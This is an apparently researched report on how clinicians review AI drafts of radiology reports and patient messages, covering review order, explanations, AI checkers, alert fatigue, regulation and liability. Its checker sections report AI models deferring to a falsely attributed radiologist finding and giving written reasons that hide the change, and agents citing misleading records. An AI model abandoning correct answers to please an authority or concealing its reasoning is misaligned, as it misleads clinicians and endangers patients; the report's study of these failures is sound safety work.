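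The better order depends on how often the AI is right when the clinician would have been wrong, compared with the reverse. If a model assesses heart size well but small nodules poorly, the better order could differ between two sentences of the same draft.

The physician-first order leaves a useful record of what the physician thought unaided. Everett and colleagues could see that scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians saw the AI's assessment and fell in 12, or about one case in twelve. If physicians see the AI's assessment first, nobody can identify the cases in which it made them do worse.

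Everett and colleagues also found that the AI anchored on the physicians' diagnoses, even though it was instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of the physician-first cases, compared with 3% of the AI-first cases. A second opinion that repeats the physician's own diagnoses adds little and may make a mistaken physician more confident.

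The remedy is to have the clinician and the AI work in parallel, each producing an answer before either has access to the other's. This is easy to arrange in radiology, where the draft is usually ready before the radiologist opens the image. The software could hide the draft until the radiologist records an opinion. This is less relevant for visit notes, because the physician examines the patient before any draft exists.

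### What a second reading costs

Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist who studies AI in radiology, favours reading every image twice, first without the AI and then with it, as a possible safeguard against AI mistakes. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), he says his team's experiments found that mistaken AI can lead radiologists into errors on images they had read correctly without it. He expects reading twice to take longer but also to reduce the radiologist's legal liability for a missed finding.

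In Everett and colleagues' trial, the physician-first order took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions raised the difference to 92 seconds (about 15%), which was statistically significant. Physicians in both groups had to work through every case, whereas in radiology the alternative to reading twice is editing a draft, so the extra time would be greater there.

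Radiologists at Northwestern averaged 189 seconds per X-ray unaided and 160 with a draft. If they wrote a full report first and then spent 15 seconds comparing it with the AI's findings, each X-ray would take 204 seconds, by a rough estimate. Over 100 X-rays, that is about 74 minutes more than editing drafts and 25 minutes more than working without AI.

A quicker version would ask for only a brief opinion first. The radiologist searches the image, dictates something like "right base pneumonia, nodule near collarbone", and then sees the draft, which supplies the measurements, normal findings and formatting. If drafts mainly save typing, this version would still save much of it while requiring a search of the whole image. But a hurried radiologist can dictate "no change" after a glance, and the software can't detect this.

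### Do explanations help?

An explanation ought to help a reviewer more than a bare diagnosis does, because a mistake may be visible in the reasoning. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this with 101 US radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short history and one or two CT or MRI images. One group worked without AI. The others saw one of three types of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

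| GPT-4's output | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses as often as those who saw almost no explanation.

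Much of the benefit may have come from more accurate advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its correct diagnoses from 15 to 16 of the 20 cases, and one extra correct diagnosis could account for up to five of the 7.2 points that separated the two groups of radiologists. Spitzer and colleagues also looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. In those cases, the radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, and the reasoning had no significant effect. They note that this analysis excludes the cases where the AI's output made the most difference.

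Radiologists often followed a wrong first choice when the AI gave them a ranked list of diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that this happened because a list of five can give the impression that it covers every possibility. Doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on the first, but a list supplied by the AI may not have the same effect.

An earlier trial also gives little support for using explanations as a safeguard. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians written cases with recommendations from a systematically biased model. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), the recommendations made the clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the loss of accuracy. Highlighting part of an image can show where a finding came from, but a clinician still has to judge whether the finding is real.

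Citations may even make wrong advice more harmful. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared physicians' answers to medical questions before and after they saw a language model's answer. The results depended strongly on whether the model's answer came with a citation that appeared to support it:

| Situation | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
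|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician adopted the model's answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician kept their own answer | 92% | 35% |

When the model's answer had a supporting citation, physicians accepted 43 more of every 100 useful corrections, but also gave up 57 more of every 100 correct answers of their own. On these figures, citations help only if the model corrects physicians' wrong answers at least a third more often than it contradicts their right ones. A strong model may easily do so. But the figures compare answers that happened to have supporting citations with answers that didn't, so the wrong answers with citations may also have been more plausible in other ways.

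These results suggest that explanations often work by persuading the reviewer, which helps when the advice is right. To help a reviewer catch errors, an explanation has to make the draft quicker to check against the evidence. For example, "nodule near the collarbone" could link to the exact spot on the scan, and a sentence in a visit note could link to the ten seconds of recording behind it, though neither link would reveal an omission.

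### A second AI as checker

If clinicians miss errors because checking is tedious, hospitals could have a second AI do some of the checking. Tedium doesn't affect software, which can compare every sentence of a report with every other sentence.

In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues tested the language model DeepSeek-R1 as a proofreader of Chinese emergency reports. In 100 reports with 64 planted errors, it found 84.4% of the errors with six example reports in its instructions and 60.9% without them. Senior and attending radiologists found 68.8% to 93.8%, and trainees found about half.

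The checker read only the text. It could detect that a finger was the left one in the findings and the right one in the conclusion, or that a 1.2 cm lesion had become 1.2 mm. It was also good at detecting "omissions", by which Shen and colleagues mean words or findings missing from one part of a report that another part shows should be there. It couldn't detect that a nodule had been left out of the report entirely, because it had no access to the image. A careful reader could also find most of the errors this kind of software finds, though many readers evidently don't.

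Checkers can also work on a document before any clinician sees it. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), six AI agents (language models that can look up records and write to them) prepared three kinds of radiology documents in a simulated hospital system: summaries of who had been told about a finding, drafts for cancer team meetings, and updates on follow-up scans. In 43 of the 91 test situations, one document contained misleading information, such as the wrong side in a transfer letter.

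The researchers compared three levels of protection:

| Protection | Attempts with a high-severity error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary access permissions | 19.4% |
| With 11 fixed rules added | 16.7% |
| With the rules and an AI checker | 13.2% |

The fixed rules checked, for example, whether a cited report existed, was current and belonged to the right examination. The effect of these rules alone could be due to chance. The rules and the AI checker, which compared each statement with the source documents, together removed about a third of the serious errors.

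In one example, a CT scan had revealed an unexpected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and nobody had recorded telling the patient's doctors. According to the previous day's chest X-ray report, someone had phoned about a different finding, some fluid around the lung. The agent listed that finding in the CT summary as already communicated, which could have led a reader to think the doctors knew the scan's results. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another examination. The agent then removed the entry and asked for someone to communicate the embolism in person.

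### Shared errors

A checker is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the system it checks. Suppose 5% of drafts contain a harmful error and the checker misses 10% of those errors. Then 0.5% of drafts contain an undetected error. But if both systems tend to mistake the same faint nodules for normal lung, the checker might miss 60% of the errors, and 3% of drafts would contain an undetected error.

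Eminovic and colleagues found signs of this problem. In the situations with a misleading document, the agents opened it in 83% of attempts, whether or not they then made an error, and 58% of the false statements cited it. The agents had the information and misjudged it. A checker that reads the same documents can misjudge them too, which may be why two thirds of the serious errors remained. For one of the six agents, the checker was the same model.

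*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) suggests that a checker may also adopt errors it wouldn't have made alone. The researchers gave four Anthropic models 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images. After each model committed to an answer, they showed it a false finding, either as the output of an image-analysis tool or as a sentence attributed to a radiologist.

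The most advanced of the four models abandoned a correct answer in one of 13 cases when the false finding came from the tool, but in ten of 13 when it came from the supposed radiologist. The least advanced abandoned its correct answer in most cases, whichever the source. When the models changed their answers, their written reasons almost never mentioned a conflict. In one case, one model first described the diaphragm as normally curved but, after reading the false finding, reported that the curve was missing, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist".

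Roy and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this small pilot, for which they had planned to use 251 questions. The radiologist's sentence arrived as ordinary text, while the model had to request the tool's output, so the form of the message, rather than its supposed source, may explain the difference. Still, together with Everett and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 tended to repeat physicians' diagnoses, the pilot gives good reason to withhold the draft and the radiologist's opinion from a checker until it has recorded its own findings. A simple program can then compare the two lists of findings. The pilot also gives reason to distrust a checker's written explanation, because the one about the diaphragm gave no sign that the model had changed its answer.

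### False alarms and alert fatigue

An accurate checker can still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose 2% of drafts contain a harmful error, and a checker has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. Out of 1,000 drafts:

- 20 are wrong, and the checker flags 18 of them.
- 980 are right, and the checker flags 98 of them.

The clinician receives 116 alerts, of which 18 are correct, so the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) is about 16%. It is this low because correct drafts outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1, so even a small error rate on the correct drafts produces many false alerts. For half of the alerts to be correct, the checker's specificity would have to be about 98%.

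As drafts improve, a larger share of alerts are false. If only 0.5% of drafts were wrong, the same checker would still raise about 100 false alerts per 1,000 drafts, and only about 4% of its alerts would be right.

This explains why Shen and colleagues' results in real reports look much better. They ran DeepSeek-R1 on 800 emergency reports that nobody had yet checked. Of its alerts, 117 identified a true error and about 90 were false, a positive predictive value of 56.5%. But the reports contained many errors, including misspellings and wrong punctuation. If only 16 of the 800 reports (2%) had contained an error and the checker had found them all, the positive predictive value with the same 90 false alerts would have been 15%.

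Whether 16% is acceptable depends on what clinicians do with the alerts. If each alert takes a minute to investigate, a clinician spends about six and a half minutes per error found, which is little time to catch a missed cancer. But clinicians who receive many false alerts may begin to dismiss all alerts, a problem known as alert fatigue.

In a hypothetical hospital, reviewers without alerts catch 60% of the 20 errors and sign off on the other eight. With the checker, reviewers who take each alert seriously correct 90% of the 18 flagged errors. They relax on drafts without an alert and catch only a quarter of the other two errors, but they still sign off on just three or four in total. If fatigue sets in and they correct only half of the flagged errors, they sign off on ten or eleven, more than the eight they missed without the checker.

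One way to reduce the number of false alerts clinicians see is to send alerts to the AI agent first. In Eminovic and colleagues' simulation, between 64% and 68% of the blocked actions would not have caused an error. That many false alerts would exhaust a radiologist, but the simulation returned the blocks to the agent, which could revise its work twice, and the agents' success at their tasks did not fall detectably. A hospital could run a sensitive but error-prone checker on drafts before clinicians see them, and interrupt clinicians only when the checker and the agent still disagree. The risk is that an agent may delete a true statement to satisfy the checker, so a false alarm would lead to an omission.

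### Graded alerts in Nairobi clinics

Another way to limit fatigue is to vary how forcefully the software interrupts. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a system called AI Consult, which runs in the background while a clinician fills in the patient's record and returns one of three signals. Green means it found no concern, yellow offers advice the clinician can choose to open, and red displays a warning the clinician has to acknowledge.

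*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without AI Consult over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians rated a sample of the records and found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The researchers estimate that AI Consult would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year at Penda and treatment errors in 29,000. They found no significant difference in how patients said they were doing afterwards. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, took part in the study.

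This is stronger evidence than any vignette trial, because the patients were real and the clinicians were as busy as usual. It may not transfer to the review of AI drafts, for two reasons. AI Consult checks work the clinician has already done, so the clinician has a view of the case before any alert appears. Errors were also common, so a much larger share of alerts will be right than in the 2% example. If preventing errors in 22,000 visits is a 16% reduction, about 137,000 visits a year would have contained an error without AI Consult.

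Korom and colleagues also found that clinics had to actively encourage clinicians to use the software. A hospital that simply switches on a similar system should expect less from it.

### What a hospital could adopt now

Of these prompts, only AI Consult's graded alerts have evidence of fewer errors in live care, so a hospital whose clinicians still write their own notes has a reasonable case for trying something similar. The Lahore nudge has one positive trial on written cases, which justifies a pilot that records what clinicians do when the light is wrong. There is evidence that step-by-step explanations and citations change what clinicians decide, but not that they make clinicians better at rejecting wrong advice. The Shen and Eminovic teams measured how well their checkers found errors, but didn't test whether clinicians who received the alerts signed better reports.

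The order of work is harder to settle by experiment alone, because the best order will change as models improve. Having clinicians record a brief opinion before they see the draft is still a proposal, and so is linking each sentence of the draft to its evidence.

Drafting software could also change the default. At present, any sentence the reviewer doesn't edit goes into the report. A draft could instead leave the side and size of each finding blank for the radiologist to fill in from the image. Reviewers could then no longer accept a wrong side by leaving it alone, and they would have to add only a few words per report. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a systematic review, found that 19 of 24 nudges improved care in hospitals, and that changing a default was the most common kind. These nudges mostly concerned prescriptions and laboratory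 tests, and the review doesn't show that a new default would help with AI drafts.

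## Who answers for a signed draft, and can the signer carry that responsibility?

Reviewers will miss some errors whatever prompts they see. When a missed error harms a patient, people tend to blame the clinician who signed the draft. Regulators in Europe and the United States require or assume human review of AI output, but don't specify how many errors the reviewer has to catch.

A clinician can reasonably answer for a few specific checks on each draft, but cannot guarantee the safety of a whole system while reviewing its drafts one at a time, in less time than it would take to write them.

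### The EU and the power to override

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, published by the European Commission, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, which include AI medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly and stop it safely. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any situation. A drafting product that made it hard to delete a sentence or start from a blank page would probably not meet this requirement.

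The wording on automation bias is weaker. Developers only have to enable reviewers to stay aware that people may trust the output automatically or too much. But awareness alone has little effect, as wrong advice still misled the Lahore physicians after their AI training.

The EU AI Act places its human oversight duties on the developer and the hospital, so a radiologist who overlooks a nodule hasn't broken Article 14. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" might include enough time to read the image, but the Act doesn't mention time.

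When an AI system identifies a person remotely from biometric data, such as their face, the Act normally requires two competent people to verify the match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control. It doesn't require a second reviewer for AI that detects tumours.

Article 14 doesn't bind the makers of medical devices yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules will now apply to standalone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The later date applies to medical devices, according to the law firm CMS.

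The 2028 date may not settle how the AI Act applies to these products, because the Commission has proposed making the medical device rules their primary framework (Taylor Wessing, 2026). For now, companies can sell drafting software such as a2z-Drafter in Europe without meeting Article 14, but they must comply with the device rules. Other parts of the AI Act, including rules on AI literacy and transparency, already apply, according to the European Commission's timeline.

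### The FDA and the time to review

The FDA's current guidance on software that helps clinicians make decisions dates from 29 January 2026. It explains which software counts as a medical device. It is not binding, and it doesn't tell clinicians how to review anything. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a product escapes device regulation only if it meets four criteria:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
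- It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines.
- It supports the clinician's judgment with recommendations and doesn't replace or direct that judgment.
- The clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

Software that drafts a report from an X-ray fails the first criterion, so it is a device no matter how carefully the radiologist reviews the draft. The FDA is more lenient with software that summarises a radiologist's own findings, which makes sense because the radiologist has already read the image. Even if such software recommends a specific diagnosis, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules as long as only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and a clinician is meant to review, revise and finalise the text. AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology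 may find opening in updated FDA guidance* quotes one specialist who expects this to affect some secondary uses of AI but not traditional image analysis.

The fourth criterion is the most relevant to review. The FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions unable to meet it, because the clinician "is unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the basis for the recommendation. The agency adds that automation bias increases when people must act urgently.

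This reasoning also applies outside emergencies. A radiologist with 80 other X-rays waiting may have no more time for a routine one than for an urgent one. But the FDA considers how urgent the decision is, not how long the queue is, so a product can meet the criterion even if the clinicians using it have no time to review its recommendations.

The FDA recommends that software point out missing or unexpected data, which would help reviewers a good deal. In the earlier painkiller example, a line giving the date of the medication list would have shown the doctor what to check.

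Having a clinician review the output can also determine whether the FDA regulates a product. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients is a device, but similar software that gives them to a clinician may not be, if it meets all four criteria. If the clinician then forwards the text after only a glance, the patient gets much the same advice as from a regulated product, but the FDA hasn't checked it and the clinician has barely done so.

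### The unfinished rules for generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and invited comments until 19 October. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the paper outlines a way to rate a product's risk by how autonomous the software is and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Covington points out that the FDA hasn't explained how these ratings relate to its existing classes of low-, moderate- and high-risk devices, or what testing each rating would require.

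Software that drafts imaging reports is hard to place on the first axis, autonomy, because a radiologist's signature limits the software only if the radiologist catches its errors. If reviewers catch only 25% of harmful errors, the other 75% still reach patients. If the FDA plans to require less testing because a radiologist signs each report, it should first ask the company for evidence that reviewers catch errors.

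The paper also suggests a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify. The software would first go through standard tests, and the company would then confirm its performance in clinical use. This might partly solve the problem of testing a product that can write almost anything, since medical exams don't cover every disease either. However, a doctor who passes an exam on 50 diseases has probably learned the others the same way, while a model can be excellent at 50 findings and poor at the next one.

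The paper creates no new requirements, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, although Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, has said that the goal is formal guidance. The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. It had not yet developed its policy when Reuter (2026) covered the comments in November in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*. For now, companies with Breakthrough designations are developing drafting products without knowing exactly what evidence the FDA will want about the people who review the drafts.

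### California's exemption for reviewed messages

California's AB 3030 took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the law firm BCLP. It applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to send patients clinical information. They must tell the patient that AI generated the message and explain how to contact a person. In a video message, the disclaimer must stay on screen throughout.

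Subdivision (b) of the California Health and Safety Code's *Section § 1339.75* exempts a message from both requirements if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" it. The exemption wasn't in the original bill. The Medical Board of California (2024) listed it among recent amendments in papers for its August 2024 meeting.

There is a reasonable case for the exemption. A physician who has checked a reply and agrees with it is giving their own advice, and patients would soon skip a warning that appeared on every message. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to have someone review the drafts.

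But the California law sets no standard for the review. Most physicians in the Biro simulation failed to correct the reply that missed diabetic ketoacidosis. If they had sent it to a real family in California, they could probably have claimed to have read and reviewed it. The parents would have received no notice that AI wrote the advice about a stomach bug and no instructions for reaching a person. A notice could do the most good in this situation, because a worried parent who knew the advice came from AI might phone the clinic.

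A physician who sends drafts without opening them can't honestly claim the exemption. Violations by physicians fall under the jurisdiction of the state's medical boards (California Legislature, 2024). A board could easily identify a message that nobody had opened if the software keeps a log, but it would find it much harder to tell a careful review from a ten-second one.

### What mock jurors blamed radiologists for

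These rules don't decide who pays when a signed draft harms a patient. In the United States, a jury in a malpractice case may decide that. Michael Bernstein, the psychologist who favours reading every image twice, and his team gave mock jurors cases in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality. The cases differed in whether and how the radiologist had used AI, and in what the jurors knew about the AI's errors.

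In his interview with AJMC, Bernstein describes three results:

- Jurors considered the radiologist more liable for missing an abnormality that the AI had found than for missing one without AI.
- They sided with the patient more often if the radiologist had read the image only once, after seeing the AI's result, than if the radiologist had first read it alone and then again with AI.
- People who knew the AI's error rate were more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly disagreed with it.

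Bernstein gives only the direction of these effects in the interview, so a hospital can't use them to estimate how much a second reading would reduce its legal risk. Mock jurors also have less information than real ones, who hear from expert witnesses and argue with each other before deciding. Still, the results are plausible, because a radiologist who dismissed a correct warning looks careless in hindsight, and Bernstein suspects that people have "magical thinking about AI" and overestimate its accuracy.

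Telling the jury the software's error rate can correct that impression. Suppose only one in ten of the brain scans it flags really has a bleed. A radiologist doing the job properly will then dismiss nine flags in ten, and a jury that knows this may accept that a wrong dismissal was an honest mistake. But if a later version is right about nine flags in ten, hearing that figure could make the jury think worse of a radiologist who wrongly dismissed one.

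The legal advantage of reading twice doesn't depend on the quality of the first reading. A radiologist could glance at the image, record "normal", open the draft and still tell a jury that there were two readings. A hospital that adopts double reading mainly for legal protection may get the protection without improving accuracy.

### The pressure on a signer who disagrees

When a draft contains a finding that the radiologist doubts, the radiologist has to keep it or delete it.

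| Radiologist's decision | The finding is real | The finding is false |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | The patient gets treatment | The patient may have unnecessary tests |
| Delete it | The patient goes untreated, and the stored draft shows that the AI was right | The patient avoids unnecessary tests, and probably nobody notices |

The worst outcome for the radiologist is deleting a real finding from the AI draft, because the stored draft would be strong evidence for the patient's lawyer. Deleting a false finding helps the patient at least as much as many corrections do, but the radiologist gains nothing from it. Radiologists therefore have a reason to keep doubtful findings and recommend another scan.

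*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *BMJ*, 2026) describes the same dilemma. An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, but the AI marks it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the AI's opinion could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. An endocrinologist who overrides it has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and risks liability if the AI was right.

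Suppose the endocrinologist thinks such nodules have a 2% chance of being cancer even after the AI's warning. Doing biopsies on 50 of these patients would find one cancer and put 49 people through a needle and a worrying wait. That may not be worth it for the patients, since many thyroid cancers grow slowly. But an endocrinologist who would be blamed for a missed cancer and not for 49 needless biopsies has little reason to weigh the two fairly.

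The fear of contradicting the AI affects how radiologists treat the findings in a draft, but it doesn't make them search harder for omissions, which are the hardest errors to find. If the draft leaves out a nodule and the radiologist misses it too, the radiologist may still face a lawsuit, but the plaintiff's lawyer has no stored draft that contradicts the report.

Fear of lawsuits may also tempt hospitals to delete drafts after sign-off. That would be a mistake, because without the drafts nobody can tell which errors the reviewers corrected.

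The radiology societies' joint statement describes two problems, automation bias and algorithm aversion. To avoid both, a radiologist has to override the software sometimes, and some of those overrides will be wrong. Hospitals could help by making clear that a reasoned override is part of the job even when it turns out badly.

### The case against relying on the signer

Critics of clinician review make three main objections. The first is that people can't stay watchful for long enough. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) warn against depending on clinicians' vigilance and suggest ways to design systems that make it more effective. The Nottingham and Biro experiments support the warning.

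Another objection is that organisations expect physicians both to use AI to reduce errors and to know when it is wrong, as Shefali Patil and two colleagues argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* quotes one of them, Christopher Myers, calling this "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians". Physicians can err by following bad advice or ignoring good advice, and they often can't see how the system reached its answer. The article also cites research in which people consistently held physicians more liable than hospitals, AI vendors or regulators.

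Toro-Tobon and his colleagues go further and argue that clinician review moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They say review can't serve as a failsafe because it assumes that clinicians can reliably detect errors in complex systems while also caring for patients. They write that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before use. This slightly oversimplifies the EU's position, since Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee and override a system, but not that they approve every output.

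The argument about responsibility is the strongest of the three, because developers can often reduce errors more easily than reviewers can. If 5% of drafts contain a harmful error and reviewers catch 60% of them, a radiologist who signs 100 drafts a day signs two with harmful errors. To halve that number, either the developer has to halve the model's error rate or every reviewer has to consistently catch 80% of errors. If only the reviewer is blamed, the developer has less reason to reduce the model's errors.

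### What the clinician adds

Supporters of clinician review have good replies, though each works better for some drafts than for others.

A physician who has treated someone for ten years can see that a polite reply about tiredness is wrong for a patient who normally never complains. But the nurses who answered shared inboxes at Stanford may never have met the patients they wrote to, and a radiologist often knows only what the referring doctor wrote on the request.

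A clinician can also act outside the system's scope. a2z-Drafter looks for up to 182 findings, but a radiologist can report something that isn't on the list, phone the ward or ask for a different scan. This advantage depends on the radiologist looking beyond the draft.

Patients can hold a clinician to account by asking for an explanation, complaining to a licensing board or suing. Unlike software, a clinician can testify under oath and lose a licence. For many patients, this accountability may matter as much as the error rate, especially after something has gone wrong.

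These are good reasons to keep a clinician involved, but they don't mean the clinician will reliably catch errors. Accountability is fairer when it matches what each party controls. The physician can answer for not asking a woman with constant nausea whether she might be pregnant. The hospital should answer for giving the physician 200 messages to check in an afternoon, and the developer should answer for a model whose drafts rarely include such questions.

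### Price's narrow roles

Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, proposes that regulators rely less on individual clinicians, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*.

In the short term, Price wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited oversight roles, with training and continuing support. Clinicians now have a broad "corrective role" in which they are supposed to catch mistakes, adjust for the patient's situation and notice bias. Price argues that most lack the time or expertise to do all this, particularly in poorer hospitals, which also have fewer staff to test software before clinicians use it.

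Bias is one reason the role should be narrower. Price describes an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others, because it had learned features of the first hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. Developers also disclose little that would help a clinician anticipate such failures. Fewer than 5% of the AI systems the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 came with information about the race of the patients in their data.

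Detecting this kind of bias is a job for the department, because one clinician would struggle to notice it. In a hypothetical department, each radiologist reviews 40 AI-drafted X-ray reports a day, and a tenth of the patients belong to a group for which the model makes harmful errors in 10% of drafts, compared with 5% for other patients. Over 20 working days, a radiologist who catches 60% of errors would correct about five in this group, compared with two or three if the error rate were 5%, and that difference could easily be chance. But 25 such radiologists would together correct about 120 instead of 60, which would be easy to notice if somebody counted the corrections.

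Patil and her colleagues also suggest that organisations take on more responsibility by providing checklists for evaluating AI output, tracking clinical results and running simulation training in which physicians can make mistakes without harming anyone. A checklist adds work to every case, so it should be short. Tracking results seems more promising, because clinicians otherwise rarely find out which of their decisions about AI were right.

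In the long term, Price wants medical AI that is safe without constant oversight. The FDA would ask developers to test their products with minimal help from clinicians, in conditions like those of a clinic with little medical expertise. Experts would later audit random samples of the AI's work. This could bring specialist-level advice to places that can't afford specialists.

Testing products this way would be useful even if clinicians keep reviewing every draft, because it would show how many errors they have to catch. But dropping review requires a very low error rate. Developers may be able to achieve that for normal chest X-rays, but will find it much harder for open-ended reports with thousands of possible findings. If no clinician signs the output, someone else has to answer to the patient, most obviously the developer.

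### Which checks fit in the time saved?

A duty is realistic only if clinicians have time for it. At Northwestern, the published average saving was 29 seconds per X-ray, which is probably an overestimate. If the duties that come with a draft take longer than that, the radiologist might as well write the report unaided. The times in this table are rough guesses for a chest X-ray.

| Duty | Extra time | Does it fit? |
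|---|---|---|
| Confirm the side, size and urgency of two drafted findings | 10 to 15 seconds | Yes |
| Search the whole image for omissions | None, if the radiologist would have searched it anyway | Yes, if the draft saves only typing |
| Open and compare the last report | 30 to 60 seconds | Only in selected cases |
| Write down why a drafted finding is wrong | 1 to 2 minutes | Only now and then |
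| Judge whether the model is less accurate for patients like this one | One case can't show it | No |

A radiologist's most important duty is to search the whole image, which takes up most of a careful reading. Northwestern's radiologists had to attest that they had interpreted each image independently. They can honestly attest to that if AI drafts save them time only on dictation. A hospital that expects much larger time savings may be asking its radiologists to sign a false statement.

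Explaining overrides can quickly use up the time that drafts save. If it takes two minutes to justify deleting a false finding, one deletion takes as much time as drafts save on four X-rays. Radiologists would then have another reason to leave doubtful findings in. A hospital could ask for a click or a few words and require a full explanation only for serious disagreements.

Replies to patients leave even less time for checking, because the Stanford pilot found no time saved on average. But some checks take almost no extra time. Physicians have to read the patient's message anyway, and if they decide how urgent it is before they read the draft, they are more likely to recognise a blood clot or diabetic ketoacidosis. Opening the medication list might take a minute, so a clinic could require it only when the reply mentions a drug. One person can keep vaccination advice up to date for the whole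 system, so it makes no sense to have every physician look up the current guidance for every message.

Physicians who review visit notes have no time to replay the whole recording. But only the physician knows whether they listened to the patient's heart, and they can delete an invented examination in seconds. They can also check each drug and dose, which might take half a minute for three drugs if each prescription links to the matching part of the recording.

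## How can a hospital tell whether its reviewers catch errors?

A hospital can give reviewers drafts with known errors and count how many they correct, or have other clinicians reread a random sample of cases without seeing the drafts or the signed reports. Both methods take a lot of staff time, and no hospital appears to have published a catch rate for AI drafts in everyday care. The closest figure comes from notes dictated in 2016, in which physicians removed about half of the significant errors that reached them.

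### Why acceptance rates mislead

As with replies to patients, acceptance rates and time logs don't show how well anyone checked the drafts. If radiologists override only 2% of drafts, either the model is very good or the radiologists are passive. A 20-second sign-off could come from an expert confirming a clear chest X-ray or from a tired reader skimming the text. Time logs can still expose extreme cases, since nobody can search a CT scan of several hundred images in five seconds.

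Two more informative figures are the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer corrects (the catch rate) and the share of correct drafts that the reviewer accepts. In this made-up example, two radiologists each review 200 drafts, 20 of which contain a harmful error.

| | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts corrected | 18 of 20 (90%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Correct drafts accepted | 178 of 180 (99%) | 164 of 180 (91%) |
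| All drafts accepted | 180 of 200 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |

A and B have the same acceptance rate, but A signs two harmful errors and B signs 16. Combining the figures into one score would also mislead, because B makes the right decision on 168 of the 200 drafts (84%), while a radiologist who signed everything unread would be right on 90%.

The hospital needs both figures because a reviewer who rejected every draft would have a perfect catch rate. An edit should count as a catch only if the signed version no longer contains the harmful error, since physicians in the Biro simulation often edited a wrong draft without fixing it. It also helps to count omissions and fabrications separately, because an average catch rate of 55% could hide a serious weakness, such as a reviewer catching 90% of fabrications but only 20% of omissions.

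### Planted errors and the airport precedent

To calculate a catch rate, a hospital has to know which drafts are wrong, and the simplest way is to plant the errors itself. Airports have done something similar for years. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of passengers' bags. Screeners therefore see threats more often, which should help because people miss more targets when targets are rare. They also get regular feedback, which they couldn't get from real threats alone because those are too rare.

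The software records the share of projected threats that each screener finds. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they can work again.

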